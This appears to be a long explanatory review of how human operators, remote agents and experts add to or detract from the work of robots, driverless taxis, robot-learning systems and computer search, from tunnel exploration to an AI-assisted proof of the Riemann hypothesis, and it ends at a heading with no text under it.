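Robinson and colleagues separately analyzed four one-hour runs the team had carried out in Queensland caves. Each run scored four points, and the robots and operators together found 16 of 44 objects. The operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total. The researchers credit the operators' redirections with two additional detections, but every run had an operator, so the robots might have found those objects later on their own.

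### Novices, experts and the timing of help

Both operators in the controlled missions had taken part in about 100 runs with the system, so their results may be close to the best an operator could achieve. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested people with much less experience. Twenty-seven staff and doctoral students at CSIRO and Monash University watched a simulation of one of the tracked robots exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel by setting waypoints. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that point and compared the ground the robot covered with what it covered on its own.

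The five experienced operators and the eleven with intermediate experience improved on the unaided robot. The eleven novices did not reliably improve on it, and some of their interventions reduced coverage. Novices tended to step in early, often as soon as the robot seemed to slow or stall. Experienced operators gave it more time to recover, then placed waypoints that led it away from the trouble. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognizing the difficulty.

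Confidence was a poor indicator of skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. A team that chose its most confident member as operator could easily choose a novice.

In the third tunnel, the unaided robot did better than the guided one. The robot made its one serious mistake near the end, when it headed back along a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter, unexplored one. Few participants caught this. The result is partly due to the experiment's rules, which allowed each participant only one intervention, so anyone who had already used it could not correct the later mistake.

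The differences between groups are also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Judging by the reported degrees of freedom, the analysis treated each person's four tunnels as independent observations, but someone who intervenes too early in one tunnel is likely to do so in the next. Still, the broad pattern fits what the expert operators in Brisbane said about learning to wait.

Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to notice when it needed some. This only works if the software can detect when it needs help.

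### Software that can hand over control

Chiou and colleagues built switching software that is meant to do this by tracking the robot's progress. They tested it first in simulation, with 16 volunteers who sent a robot across a small arena and back. In one stretch, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made its autonomous navigation worse. In another, they gave the operator puzzles about rotated shapes as a distraction from driving. The sensible approach was to drive by hand through the noise and let the robot drive during the puzzles.

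The trip took an average of 418 seconds when only the operator could switch between teleoperation and autonomy, 392 when only the software could, and 374 when both could. The 418-second figure came from an experiment seven months earlier, and the same volunteers had since had practice, so it isn't a fair baseline. The other two conditions are more comparable because the volunteers tried them in rotating order. Letting the operator switch as well as the software saved about 18 seconds.

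Much of the operators' switching seems to have been unnecessary. When both the operator and the software could switch control, it switched 13.6 times per trip on average, and the software made only 1.3 of those changes. When only the software could switch, about three changes were enough. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people also switch out of habit or preference.

Their second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve volunteers searched offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented victims (meerkats for the living, teddy bears for the dead). With pure teleoperation, the search took 366 seconds on average. Letting the operator hand the driving to the robot and take it back cut the average by 10 percent, to 328 seconds. When the software could also switch who was driving, the average was 350 seconds, which was not significantly different from either.

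Some operators left the planned route to read a hazard sign. The software didn't have enough context to distinguish this pause from a failure, so it switched to autonomy, and the operators switched back. Runs in which the software switched control more often took longer, although slow operators may also have triggered more switches.

The two experiments show that a person who can delegate driving does better than one who must do all of it, and that letting software take control back can reduce that gain. Neither measures what a person adds to a robot working alone. The building search had no condition without an operator, and even the "autonomy" mode in the earlier simulation study had a person clicking destinations on a map.

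### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis avoid most of this struggle over control. The car requests help when its software can't resolve a situation, and in most fleets the person who answers can't drive it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its remote agents give advice but don't drive, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

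The requests concern situations that a person may find easier to interpret. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gives the example of an unusual road closure in its letter to Senator Edward Markey. Its remote staff offer information or a suggestion, and the truck acts on it only if the software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office also released a letter from May Mobility, whose agents can approve a choice the car proposes outside its pre-approved behavior. The car can still reject, adjust or delay the agent's suggestion.

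*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven companies' answers to the same questions, which Markey sent in February 2026. Only Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo reported a one-way communication delay of 150 milliseconds for its American agents and 250 for its agents in the Philippines. May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for advice, which a stationary car can usually wait for.

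None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies," and May Mobility argued that such figures change too quickly and aren't comparable between companies.

Staffing figures from one company give a rough upper limit on the time agents can spend on each ride. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, so even without pauses they could spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride. The real average is presumably lower, and some rides must take far more agent time than others.

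This staffing relies on cars running into trouble at different times, but an event like a large power failure can give hundreds of cars the same problem at once. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson (2026) recount that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic when a large power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. They attribute the freeze to the missing lights and don't say whether the cars were waiting for agents.

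### A wrong answer in Austin

The clearest documented case of bad advice occurred on January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

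The car had correctly stopped, but the answer it received led it to drive on. This resembles a harmful override, except that the software had requested the answer.

Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this, and the doubt seems justified. A car can reject an instruction to drive into a wall because its sensors detect the wall, but a wrong answer is much harder to reject when the car asked for help because its software couldn't decide. Milli and colleagues' simulated robots had similar trouble judging orders when their own models were incomplete.

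The report also criticizes Waymo for using agents in the Philippines who don't hold American driver's licenses. That may be a reasonable concern, but the agent in this case was in Michigan, so employing only domestic staff would not have prevented the mistake.

The cars also have trouble with school buses for reasons unrelated to bad advice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating Waymo in October 2025. NHTSA describes a car that stopped at a school bus and then drove around it, past students who were getting off. Waymo said that it would recall its software and that it had installed updates by November 17. By January, the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Lung and Carlson. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports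 that NHTSA opened another inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked.

### Why fleet records can't isolate the human contribution

A total such as Austin's two dozen incidents combines the software's mistakes with any that followed a wrong answer from a human operator. Even a complete record of which cars had help wouldn't show whether the help improved their performance, because cars request it in the hardest situations.

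Suppose that, without help, a car would make a serious mistake in one of every 10 situations where it calls an agent, but in only one of every 10,000 that it handles alone. If agents reduce the rate in the hard situations to one in 50, they prevent 80 percent of the mistakes there. The company's records would nevertheless show mistakes 200 times as often when an agent was involved. (These rates are invented, but any fleet that asks for help in difficult situations will have the same bias.)

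People also rarely notice when a remote agent answers correctly. If the agent correctly identifies a school bus, the car waits and nobody investigates. Land Line reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. That help was probably useful, but collision statistics wouldn't include it.

Waymo's chief safety officer has said that its cars are safer around school buses than people are, but that compares the guided system only with a person driving alone. Measuring what the agents add would require knowing how the same cars perform with nobody to call. They might be just as safe but spend much more time blocking the road, in which case the agents' main contribution would be to keep traffic moving.

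Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* reports Waymo's statement that the software resolves most of its requests for human help before a person responds. These cases are the closest the fleet's records come to an unaided condition, but they are probably the easier ones, so they can't show how the software would have handled the other requests alone.

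A company could measure its remote agents' contribution without leaving a car stranded. For each request, it could log the software's best guess before the agent replies, then have someone check the guess and the reply against the video. It could count how often agents corrected a wrong guess and how often they replaced a right one, much as Campagner and colleagues did with doctors. Aurora already records every remote session and reviews the recordings to improve its product, so it may have much of the necessary data.

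## Corrections as training: experiments in robot learning

When a remote agent advises a driverless taxi at a road closure, the advice helps only that car on that occasion. If engineers store the advice and retrain the software on it, later cars may handle similar closures without an agent. Researchers have studied this longer-lasting effect mostly with robot arms in laboratories. In these experiments, a person takes the controls for a few seconds, and the robot learns from what the person did.

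### Why copying a person isn't enough

The simplest way to teach a robot is to record a person doing the task and train a program to reproduce the person's actions. Roboticists call this imitation learning. They call the resulting program a policy, a rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action.

The trouble is that a competent person rarely gets into the situations a beginner gets into. A small error takes the robot somewhere slightly different from anything in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to err again, and soon it is in a situation that no demonstration covered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. Let *ε* be the share of the expert's situations in which the policy chooses the wrong action, and *T* the number of steps in the task,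 each of which can cost at most 1. The total cost *J* then satisfies

$$J_{\text{policy}} \le J_{\text{expert}} + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps and can spoil all the steps that follow. Ross and colleagues cite a constructed sequence-prediction example with a formula for the expected number of mistakes. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200. If errors didn't compound, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

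Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner make its mistakes and asks the expert what to do next. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the researchers train a policy on the demonstrations. That policy then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The researchers add these labels to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

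$$J_{\text{policy}} \le J_{\text{expert}} + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

Here *ε*ₙ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could have achieved across the situations the learners reached, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. Suppose *u* is 5 and the error rate is again one in a thousand. The middle term is then 0.5 for a 100-step task and 1 for a 200-step task, while the first bound allows extra costs of 10 and 40.

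The improvement depends on *u* staying small, so the expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If a robot tips over a cup of marbles, no later movement of its gripper will put them back. In such tasks *u* can be as large as *T*, and the improvement disappears.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, on a track that floats in space so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering. Policies trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In a second game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck up against obstacles, where the expert had never been.

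### A training run with human corrections

Labeling every situation is laborious, and a policy that only copies its teacher cannot become better than the teacher. Many newer systems therefore have a person take over only when necessary, and combine these corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns from a reward which ones lead to success. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. One of its tasks was to press a memory card into a computer motherboard.

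1. The operator drives the robot with a 3D mouse to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The researchers train a classifier on them to recognize a finished job, and its verdict serves as the reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot attempts the task from varied starting positions, and the software records its attempts in a second store.
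4. When the robot gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes the mouse, and their movements replace the policy's until they hand control back.
5. The software saves the correction in both stores, but saves the robot's own actions only in the second.
6. The software draws half of each training batch from each store, estimates which actions lead to success, and shifts the policy toward them. It sends updated policies to the robot while practice continues.

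Half of every batch comes from the smaller store, so a few seconds of correction carry more weight than a few seconds of the robot's own practice. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves, until the robot needs no help. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the job, because the software can then credit the person's success to the robot's earlier actions and overestimate how promising the robot's situation was.

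After an hour and a half of training, the robot inserted the memory card in all 100 test attempts. A version trained without corrections succeeded 48 percent of the time, even though it started with 200 demonstrations. On a two-armed task, fitting a panel to a car dashboard, the success rate was 100 percent with corrections and zero without. On a third task, flipping an object in a pan, both versions reached 100 percent, but the researchers considered live intervention impractical for that task, so the result provides little evidence about corrections.

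This is good evidence that corrections contribute something that extra demonstrations don't, but it rests on two tasks. In the paper's broader comparison, HIL-SERL averaged 100 percent and imitation learning 49.7 percent. For most of those tasks, the imitation policies also learned from a similar number of human corrections, by copying them (a method called HG-DAgger), so the difference reflects how the software used the corrections.

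HIL-SERL's near-perfect results from 2024 have not transferred well to every laboratory. In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different group at Tsinghua University ran HIL-SERL on five tasks of their own, with 60 test attempts at each. It succeeded 10 times at pushing a block into place, four times at fitting a gear, once at unscrewing a bottle cap, and never at inserting a plug or routing cables. The group's own method succeeded on 91.7 to 100 percent of attempts. However, they had adapted HIL-SERL's code to their own robot, and people seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. HIL-SERL may also have needed more time, since it originally trained for an hour or more on each task, whereas the group's method needed only 18 to 63 minutes of active training to reach 90 percent success.

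### What to learn from a correction

A correction shows that something was going wrong, roughly what sort of movement might help, and exactly what this person did about it. Recent experiments suggest that the person's exact action is the least useful of the three.

In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) began with policies that could do most of a task but often failed at the final, precise step. An operator watched eight to ten attempts per task and nudged the robot's arm when it needed help. From the nudges, the software learned to recognize the moments just before a person would step in. It also identified two or three combinations of the arm's seven joints that accounted for nearly all the corrective movement. The robot then practiced by itself, trying small adjustments along those combinations at those moments, and learned from the reward which adjustments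 worked. A second policy learned to copy the nudges directly. The table gives successes out of 12 attempts.

| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | Searching near them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker in a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Over the three tasks, copying the corrections produced 11 successes in 36 attempts, one fewer than leaving the policy unchanged, while searching near the corrections produced 27. The difference on the marker task could easily be luck, but the difference on the trays is hard to explain by chance. Copying may have done worse because a nudge suits the exact position the arm was in when the person gave it, and a sensible-looking nudge can still knock something over a moment later.

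The comparison isn't entirely fair to copying, because the copying policy could move all seven joints freely and had no practice with a reward. Singh and colleagues also trained a copying policy confined to the same few combinations of joints as the searching policy. Its adjustments were much larger (a median of 0.52 degrees against 0.14), but they don't report how often it succeeded, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from narrowing the search and how much from the extra practice.

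The Tsinghua group found something similar with a different method. Their software marks out a neighborhood around the actions people have taken, lets the robot choose freely inside it, and pulls the robot back when it strays outside. When they added a penalty for departing from the human action even inside the neighborhood, success at routing cables after about 70 minutes was 45 percent instead of 90, although they trained each version only once. Removing the neighborhood's boundary, however, raised success at fitting the gear from 95 to 100 percent, and the ReF-HIL researchers suggest that the boundary can hold the robot back when people's corrections are inconsistent.

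Some corrections are also clumsy. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers from XPENG Robotics and several universities used a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. To take over, an operator in a virtual-reality headset matches their body and hands to the robot's pose, then controls it by moving. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back, or spent time getting used to the robot's position before they made any progress. A policy trained to copy everything the operators did during takeovers did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated too.

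The *ROVE* method treats interventions as a mixture of good and bad. The software learns to estimate how promising each moment is, partly from videos of people doing the same tasks with their own hands. It then marks the 30 percent of actions that most improve this estimate as good examples and the rest as poor ones. Over three rounds of practice and intervention, successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 at erasing a whiteboard, and from 17 to 26 out of 30 at putting bread in a toaster.

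The researchers also tested where to draw the line between the operator's fumbling and the real recovery. When they treated the whole takeover as recovery, the robot succeeded in erasing the whiteboard in 50 percent of attempts. The paper compares this with 80 percent for the standard method, but the standard method also used a different setting for how far ahead the software looks. With the same setting for both, success fell from 65 percent to 50, a difference of three attempts out of 20, so the evidence for this detail is weak.

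### When to step in

A robot learns to recover from mistakes if an operator waits for them before correcting it, and to avoid them if the operator steps in sooner. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. For late corrections, the operator watched the robot and stepped in when an error happened or looked likely. For early corrections, the operator wore a headset that displayed the robot's next second and a half of planned movement in the air in front of the robot, and took over if the plan looked wrong.

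Robots that learned from late corrections performed recovery movements, such as backing off and trying again, even when nothing had gone wrong. In 120 successful attempts, policies trained to copy late corrections made 214 of these needless movements, compared with 21 for policies trained to copy early corrections.

Fewer wasted movements didn't reliably mean more successes. The next table gives success rates over 25 attempts per task, after the operator had corrected the robot during five practice attempts. "Mixed" means three practice attempts with late corrections and two with early ones. In the rows marked "preferring," the software learned from pairs of movements, one that the robot had planned and one that followed when the person took over.

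| Training method | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Copying | Late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| Copying | Early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Copying | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Preferring | Late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Preferring | Early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Preferring | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

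With copying, early and late corrections worked about equally well, and a mixture did best on all four tasks. That fits the DAgger argument, since a robot needs some examples of recovering from mistakes. With preference training, early corrections were better than late ones on every task, but the mixture was worse than either alone. After mixed corrections, the robot never finished the whole carrot task, which also involved putting the pot on the stove and closing the lid. Preference training is fragile if changing just a few practice attempts can make it fail this badly, and the paper doesn't establish why it does.

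The effect of early intervention also can't be separated from that of the headset. Novices in the tunnel simulations sometimes did harm by stepping in early, but in this experiment the operator could see what the robot was about to do. The result therefore supports early intervention only when the operator can see the robot's plan.

Watching for the right moment also ties up one person per robot. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses software to detect trouble instead. As a robot works, the software compares the robot's camera images so far with every demonstration of the task. If even the closest demonstration is too different, the software raises an alarm and the system assigns the robot to a free operator. The robot backs up to an earlier point, and the operator restores the scene if necessary and corrects the robot. The correction becomes training data.

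Across four tasks, including folding a towel and hanging a mug on a holder, the alarm's accuracy, averaged between failed and successful attempts, was nearly 95 percent. It was less accurate on the mug task, where, in a separate comparison, it caught 78 percent of failures and gave false alarms in about 18 percent of successful attempts. One false alarm came when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but eventually hung it up. Chiou and colleagues' switching software had a similar problem when operators stopped to read a sign.

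Yu and colleagues report that success rose by an average of 25.9 percent over three rounds of 30 attempts per task. This was more than four times the gain from Sirius, an earlier method that needs a person watching all the time. Their phrase "more than a four-fold increase in success rate" refers to this comparison of gains, not that the success rate itself quadrupled. The operator's share of the work fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

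Much of the advantage came from backing up, and the policies improved noticeably less when the researchers removed that step. This fits the DAgger bound, because the robot may be unable to recover when a mug is lying on its side, and a person who stands it up again makes the mistake much less serious. But it also means that people still do physical work next to the robots, even if they no longer have to watch them. Some failures also remained after training. The robot often misjudged how far the mug had rotated, a perception problem that showing it better movements doesn't fix.

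### Spoken corrections in surgery

In 2025, Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described SRT-H, a surgical robot that accepts spoken corrections, such as an instruction to move its left arm a little to the left. One policy uses camera images to produce instructions in words, and a second turns those instructions into movements. A person can therefore correct the robot's choice of what to do next without touching the controls.

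The team tested SRT-H on part of a gallbladder removal, the clipping and cutting of the duct and artery, using eight gallbladders from dead pigs. It completed the procedure on all eight without human correction. The robot did make errors, but its instruction-giving policy issued the corrections.

Completing eight procedures in a row is impressive for a task with 17 steps. But a robot with a true success rate of 69 percent would still do so about one time in 20, so the test can't establish the reliability that an operation on a patient requires. The test also used dead tissue, which doesn't bleed or move with breathing.

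### Testing without the supervisor

In nearly all these experiments, including the surgical one, the robots completed their final tests without human help. The results show that training under supervision can reduce a robot's later need for it, but not how well the trained robot would perform with a supervisor still present. That matters for surgery, where a surgeon would presumably stay in charge, and none of these tests measured how often a surgeon would interrupt a correct movement.

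Another weakness is how little of the training was repeated. The Tsinghua group's margins of error come from repeated tests of the same trained policy, so they don't show what would happen if someone trained the robot again from the beginning. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained robots on four assembly tasks but repeated the training for only one.

One trained operator made all the corrections in Johannsmeier and Narang's experiments. The same operator needed 34 to 64 percent fewer interventions to reach a similar final success rate when guiding the robot's arm by hand than when using a 3D mouse, so the number of corrections a robot needs depends partly on the controls.

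None of these experiments compared skilled operators with beginners, although the tunnel simulations suggest that the difference could be large. A beginner who takes over a robot at the wrong moment may make that attempt worse. If the software stores the takeover as an example to copy, the mistake can also affect the robot's behavior long afterward.

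## People guiding computer search in engineering, chess and mathematics

A program that searches for a delivery route or a chess move can usually try a million bad options and waste only computing time, whereas a robot that strays from what it has learned may tip over a cup of marbles. The person's main job in a computer search is therefore to tell the program where to look. Researchers can also repeat a search from the same starting point with and without a person's help, which should make the three-way comparison easy, but the most famous successes have no unaided run to compare them with.

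### Etching a hole at the lowest cost

Search is expensive when every trial uses up a silicon wafer. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, turned this problem into a game. Players had to find settings for a plasma that etches a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide.

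A recipe sets 11 controls, such as pressure, gas flows and wafer temperature. The player submits a batch of one or more recipes to a simulator, which returns six measurements of each hole and a picture of its cross-section. The game ends when a recipe meets all six targets. Each recipe costs $1,000 for the wafer and the measurements, and each batch costs another $1,000 for running the equipment. A random recipe has about three chances in 100,000 of meeting the targets.

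Six process engineers with doctorates played. They all improved quickly at first, then struggled to get the six measurements right at the same time. The three senior engineers spent about half as much as the three junior ones to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

The algorithms were three versions of Bayesian optimization, a method that builds a statistical model from the trials so far and uses it to pick the next one. The researchers ran each version 100 times, starting with 32 random recipes and no information about plasmas. They stopped any run that reached $105,000 without success. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert, and 11 of those came from the same algorithm. One losing run that the researchers allowed to continue took $739,000.

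Kanarik and colleagues then had the expert start the search and the algorithms finish it. They gave the algorithms the expert's results up to one of five handover points and a narrower range of settings that the expert had chosen. The expert had no say after that. With the earliest handover, the three algorithms beat the expert's cost in only 20, 43 and 42 percent of runs, so it was still better to let the expert finish. All three did best with the third handover point. From there, the strongest algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, including what the expert had already spent. Later handovers cost more because the expert was paying for recipes that the algorithm would have chosen better.

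This is complementarity by a wide margin, and the paper contains a clue to what the expert contributed. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that someone picking recipes at random within the expert's narrower range would beat $105,000 about 13 percent of the time. The best algorithm managed 11 percent when it searched the full range. Knowing roughly where to look was therefore worth at least as much as a sophisticated way of looking. (The estimate spends the whole budget on random recipes, so it leaves out what it cost the expert to find the range.)

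The algorithms were at a disadvantage because they couldn't use the pictures and submitted only one recipe per batch. That cost $2,000 per recipe, whereas the engineers averaged four per batch, or $1,250 per recipe. The lower price wouldn't have made the $739,000 run competitive, but it might have changed the results of some closer runs.

A bigger limitation is that all the main results start from one engineer's single attempt at one simulated process. The researchers saw the same fall and rise in cost with other players, but the savings depended on which person they paired with which algorithm. They also found the best handover point by trying all five 100 times each, whereas a factory would have to guess it in advance.

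The expert in this experiment gave guidance but could not override the algorithms, which may have helped. Engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95 percent of their recipes, while the algorithms changed many at once, gave no reasons, and sometimes made trials that seemed to undo progress. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to find this hard to watch and warn that stepping in could raise costs. They didn't test letting the engineer step in, so nobody knows how many of those overrides would have been harmful.

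People can also learn from the machine's experience. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026), researchers extracted a rule for growing gallium oxide films from an earlier machine search over four settings. An experimenter then followed the rule by hand, adjusting one setting after another, and came close to the machine's best film in 58 runs. No second experimenter worked without the rule, so we can't tell how much of this result was due to the rule rather than ordinary competence.

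### Steering a route planner

People were guiding searches long before this, on problems where each trial takes very little time or effort. One such problem is planning routes for trucks with limited space to customers who accept deliveries only at certain hours. A program typically starts with a plan and keeps making small improvements. It can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be shorter.

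Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2000) built a prototype routing system in which the user watches the routes on a display, directs the program to a promising region, and helps it when it gets stuck. The user does this by assigning each customer a high, medium or low mobility. The program may move high-mobility customers, may disturb medium-mobility customers only as a side effect, and must leave low-mobility customers alone. On standard test problems, this simple system was competitive with most published routing programs. Because the comparison was with different programs, it doesn't isolate what the user added.

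A later version replaced the simple search with tabu search, which can temporarily move to a worse plan and blocks the reversal of recent changes, so it can often escape from a dead end without help. In *Human-Guided Tabu Search*, Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002) tested users on four kinds of problem and found that guidance could still improve this stronger program, which suggests that guidance does more than make up for weak software. People also got better results by guiding tabu search than by guiding the simple search. *Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003) describes seven applications built with the same tools.

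Whether human guidance is worth paying for depends on how long the program would need to find an equally good plan by itself. A modern computer does an hour of 2002 computing in a small fraction of the time, but the dispatcher's time hasn't shrunk in the same way. Results from that period therefore can't show that a company should employ someone to steer a route planner today.

However, faster computers don't help with a goal that nobody has written down. A dispatcher may reject the shortest plan because it's hard to turn a truck in one customer's yard, information the program didn't have. Liu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, argue that many real problems are hard to specify fully, so the person has to refine the problem statement as well as guide the search. They built a routing tool on this principle and watched ten people use it. They studied how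 to design such tools, and didn't measure whether the resulting routes were better than the program's own.

### Chess after the engines improved

Chess has the longest record of people and programs working together. Kanarik and colleagues compare their strategy to early computer chess, in which a 1951 program handled only the last two moves of a game.

By the 2000s, programs could play at grandmaster level, and some tournaments, known as freestyle chess, let contestants use any help they liked. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, described the best-known one, held online in 2005, in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs using three computers won. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions. He also wrote that Hydra, a supercomputer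 built for chess, was no match for a strong human player with a fairly weak laptop.

This event is only suggestive evidence that a person plus a machine beats a machine, though people often cite it as proof. Hydra and the amateurs' computers ran different software on different hardware, and nobody entered the amateurs' three computers again without the amateurs for comparison. A knockout event also involves few games, so luck plays a large part.

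Engines have since become so strong that no grandmaster has a realistic chance against the best of them. Correspondence chess is the closest thing to freestyle chess today. Players have days for each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. Nearly all the games in its recent world championship finals have been draws.

Those draws are hard to interpret. We would expect them if people add nothing and the engines are playing one another, but also if skilled players add a little and even a large advantage in skill seldom wins a game, because a careful opponent with a good engine is so hard to beat. If 95 percent of games are drawn in a final where everyone plays 16, the average player wins 0.4 games, and one or two wins could decide the title. The winner may well have steered the game toward positions that engines misjudge, but we can't tell from a margin that small.

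The measurable human contribution in chess appears to have become very small. As expected from the veto example, occasional good corrections no longer make up for many bad ones. The person also has no other role to take on, because the rules of chess fix the goal and determine who won.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a person still has to decide what to prove and which approach to try. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

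In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Alpöge and Claude's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so the new proof uses a long chain of transformations instead. As one example of Claude's contribution, Alpöge says it suggested how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge acknowledges that he isn't yet an expert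 in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense."

This resembles the semiconductor result, in which an expert chose the region and a machine finished the search. But Alpöge's account includes no runs without a person, whereas the engineers' game had 300. He also works for the company that sells Claude and published a day after it went public, so his praise for the software should be treated with some caution, although people seldom understate their own part in a famous proof.

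Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a preview of "centaur science," in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone. Nobody has shown that this proof needed both. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI and released an incomplete draft on the same day as Alpöge. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes press coverage in which Brian Conrad, Masullo's former thesis adviser, calls the draft credible and free of major gaps. If it holds up, a person alone could have proved the hypothesis, and the machine would have contributed mainly speed, since Alpöge's timeline runs for about six weeks.

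Claude may equally well have needed less direction than it got. In his newsletter, Jack Clark quotes a startup whose AI system had a complete proof of an open conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run. The startup then gave it related problems to work on. The people there seem to have done little except choose the questions, although this too is the participants' own account, and a different conjecture may have required much more direction.

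Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people didn't have to judge its correctness line by line. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several such checkers the next day and confirmed that all the steps were valid. People still had to check that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, which is a much shorter job.

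A machine-written draft of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it unreadable. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objects that mathematics is about the question "why" and that the proof doesn't answer it. Terence Tao notes that there is at least a human author to consult. That may help less than usual, because the author himself hasn't mastered large parts of the argument.

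### Software written mostly by machines

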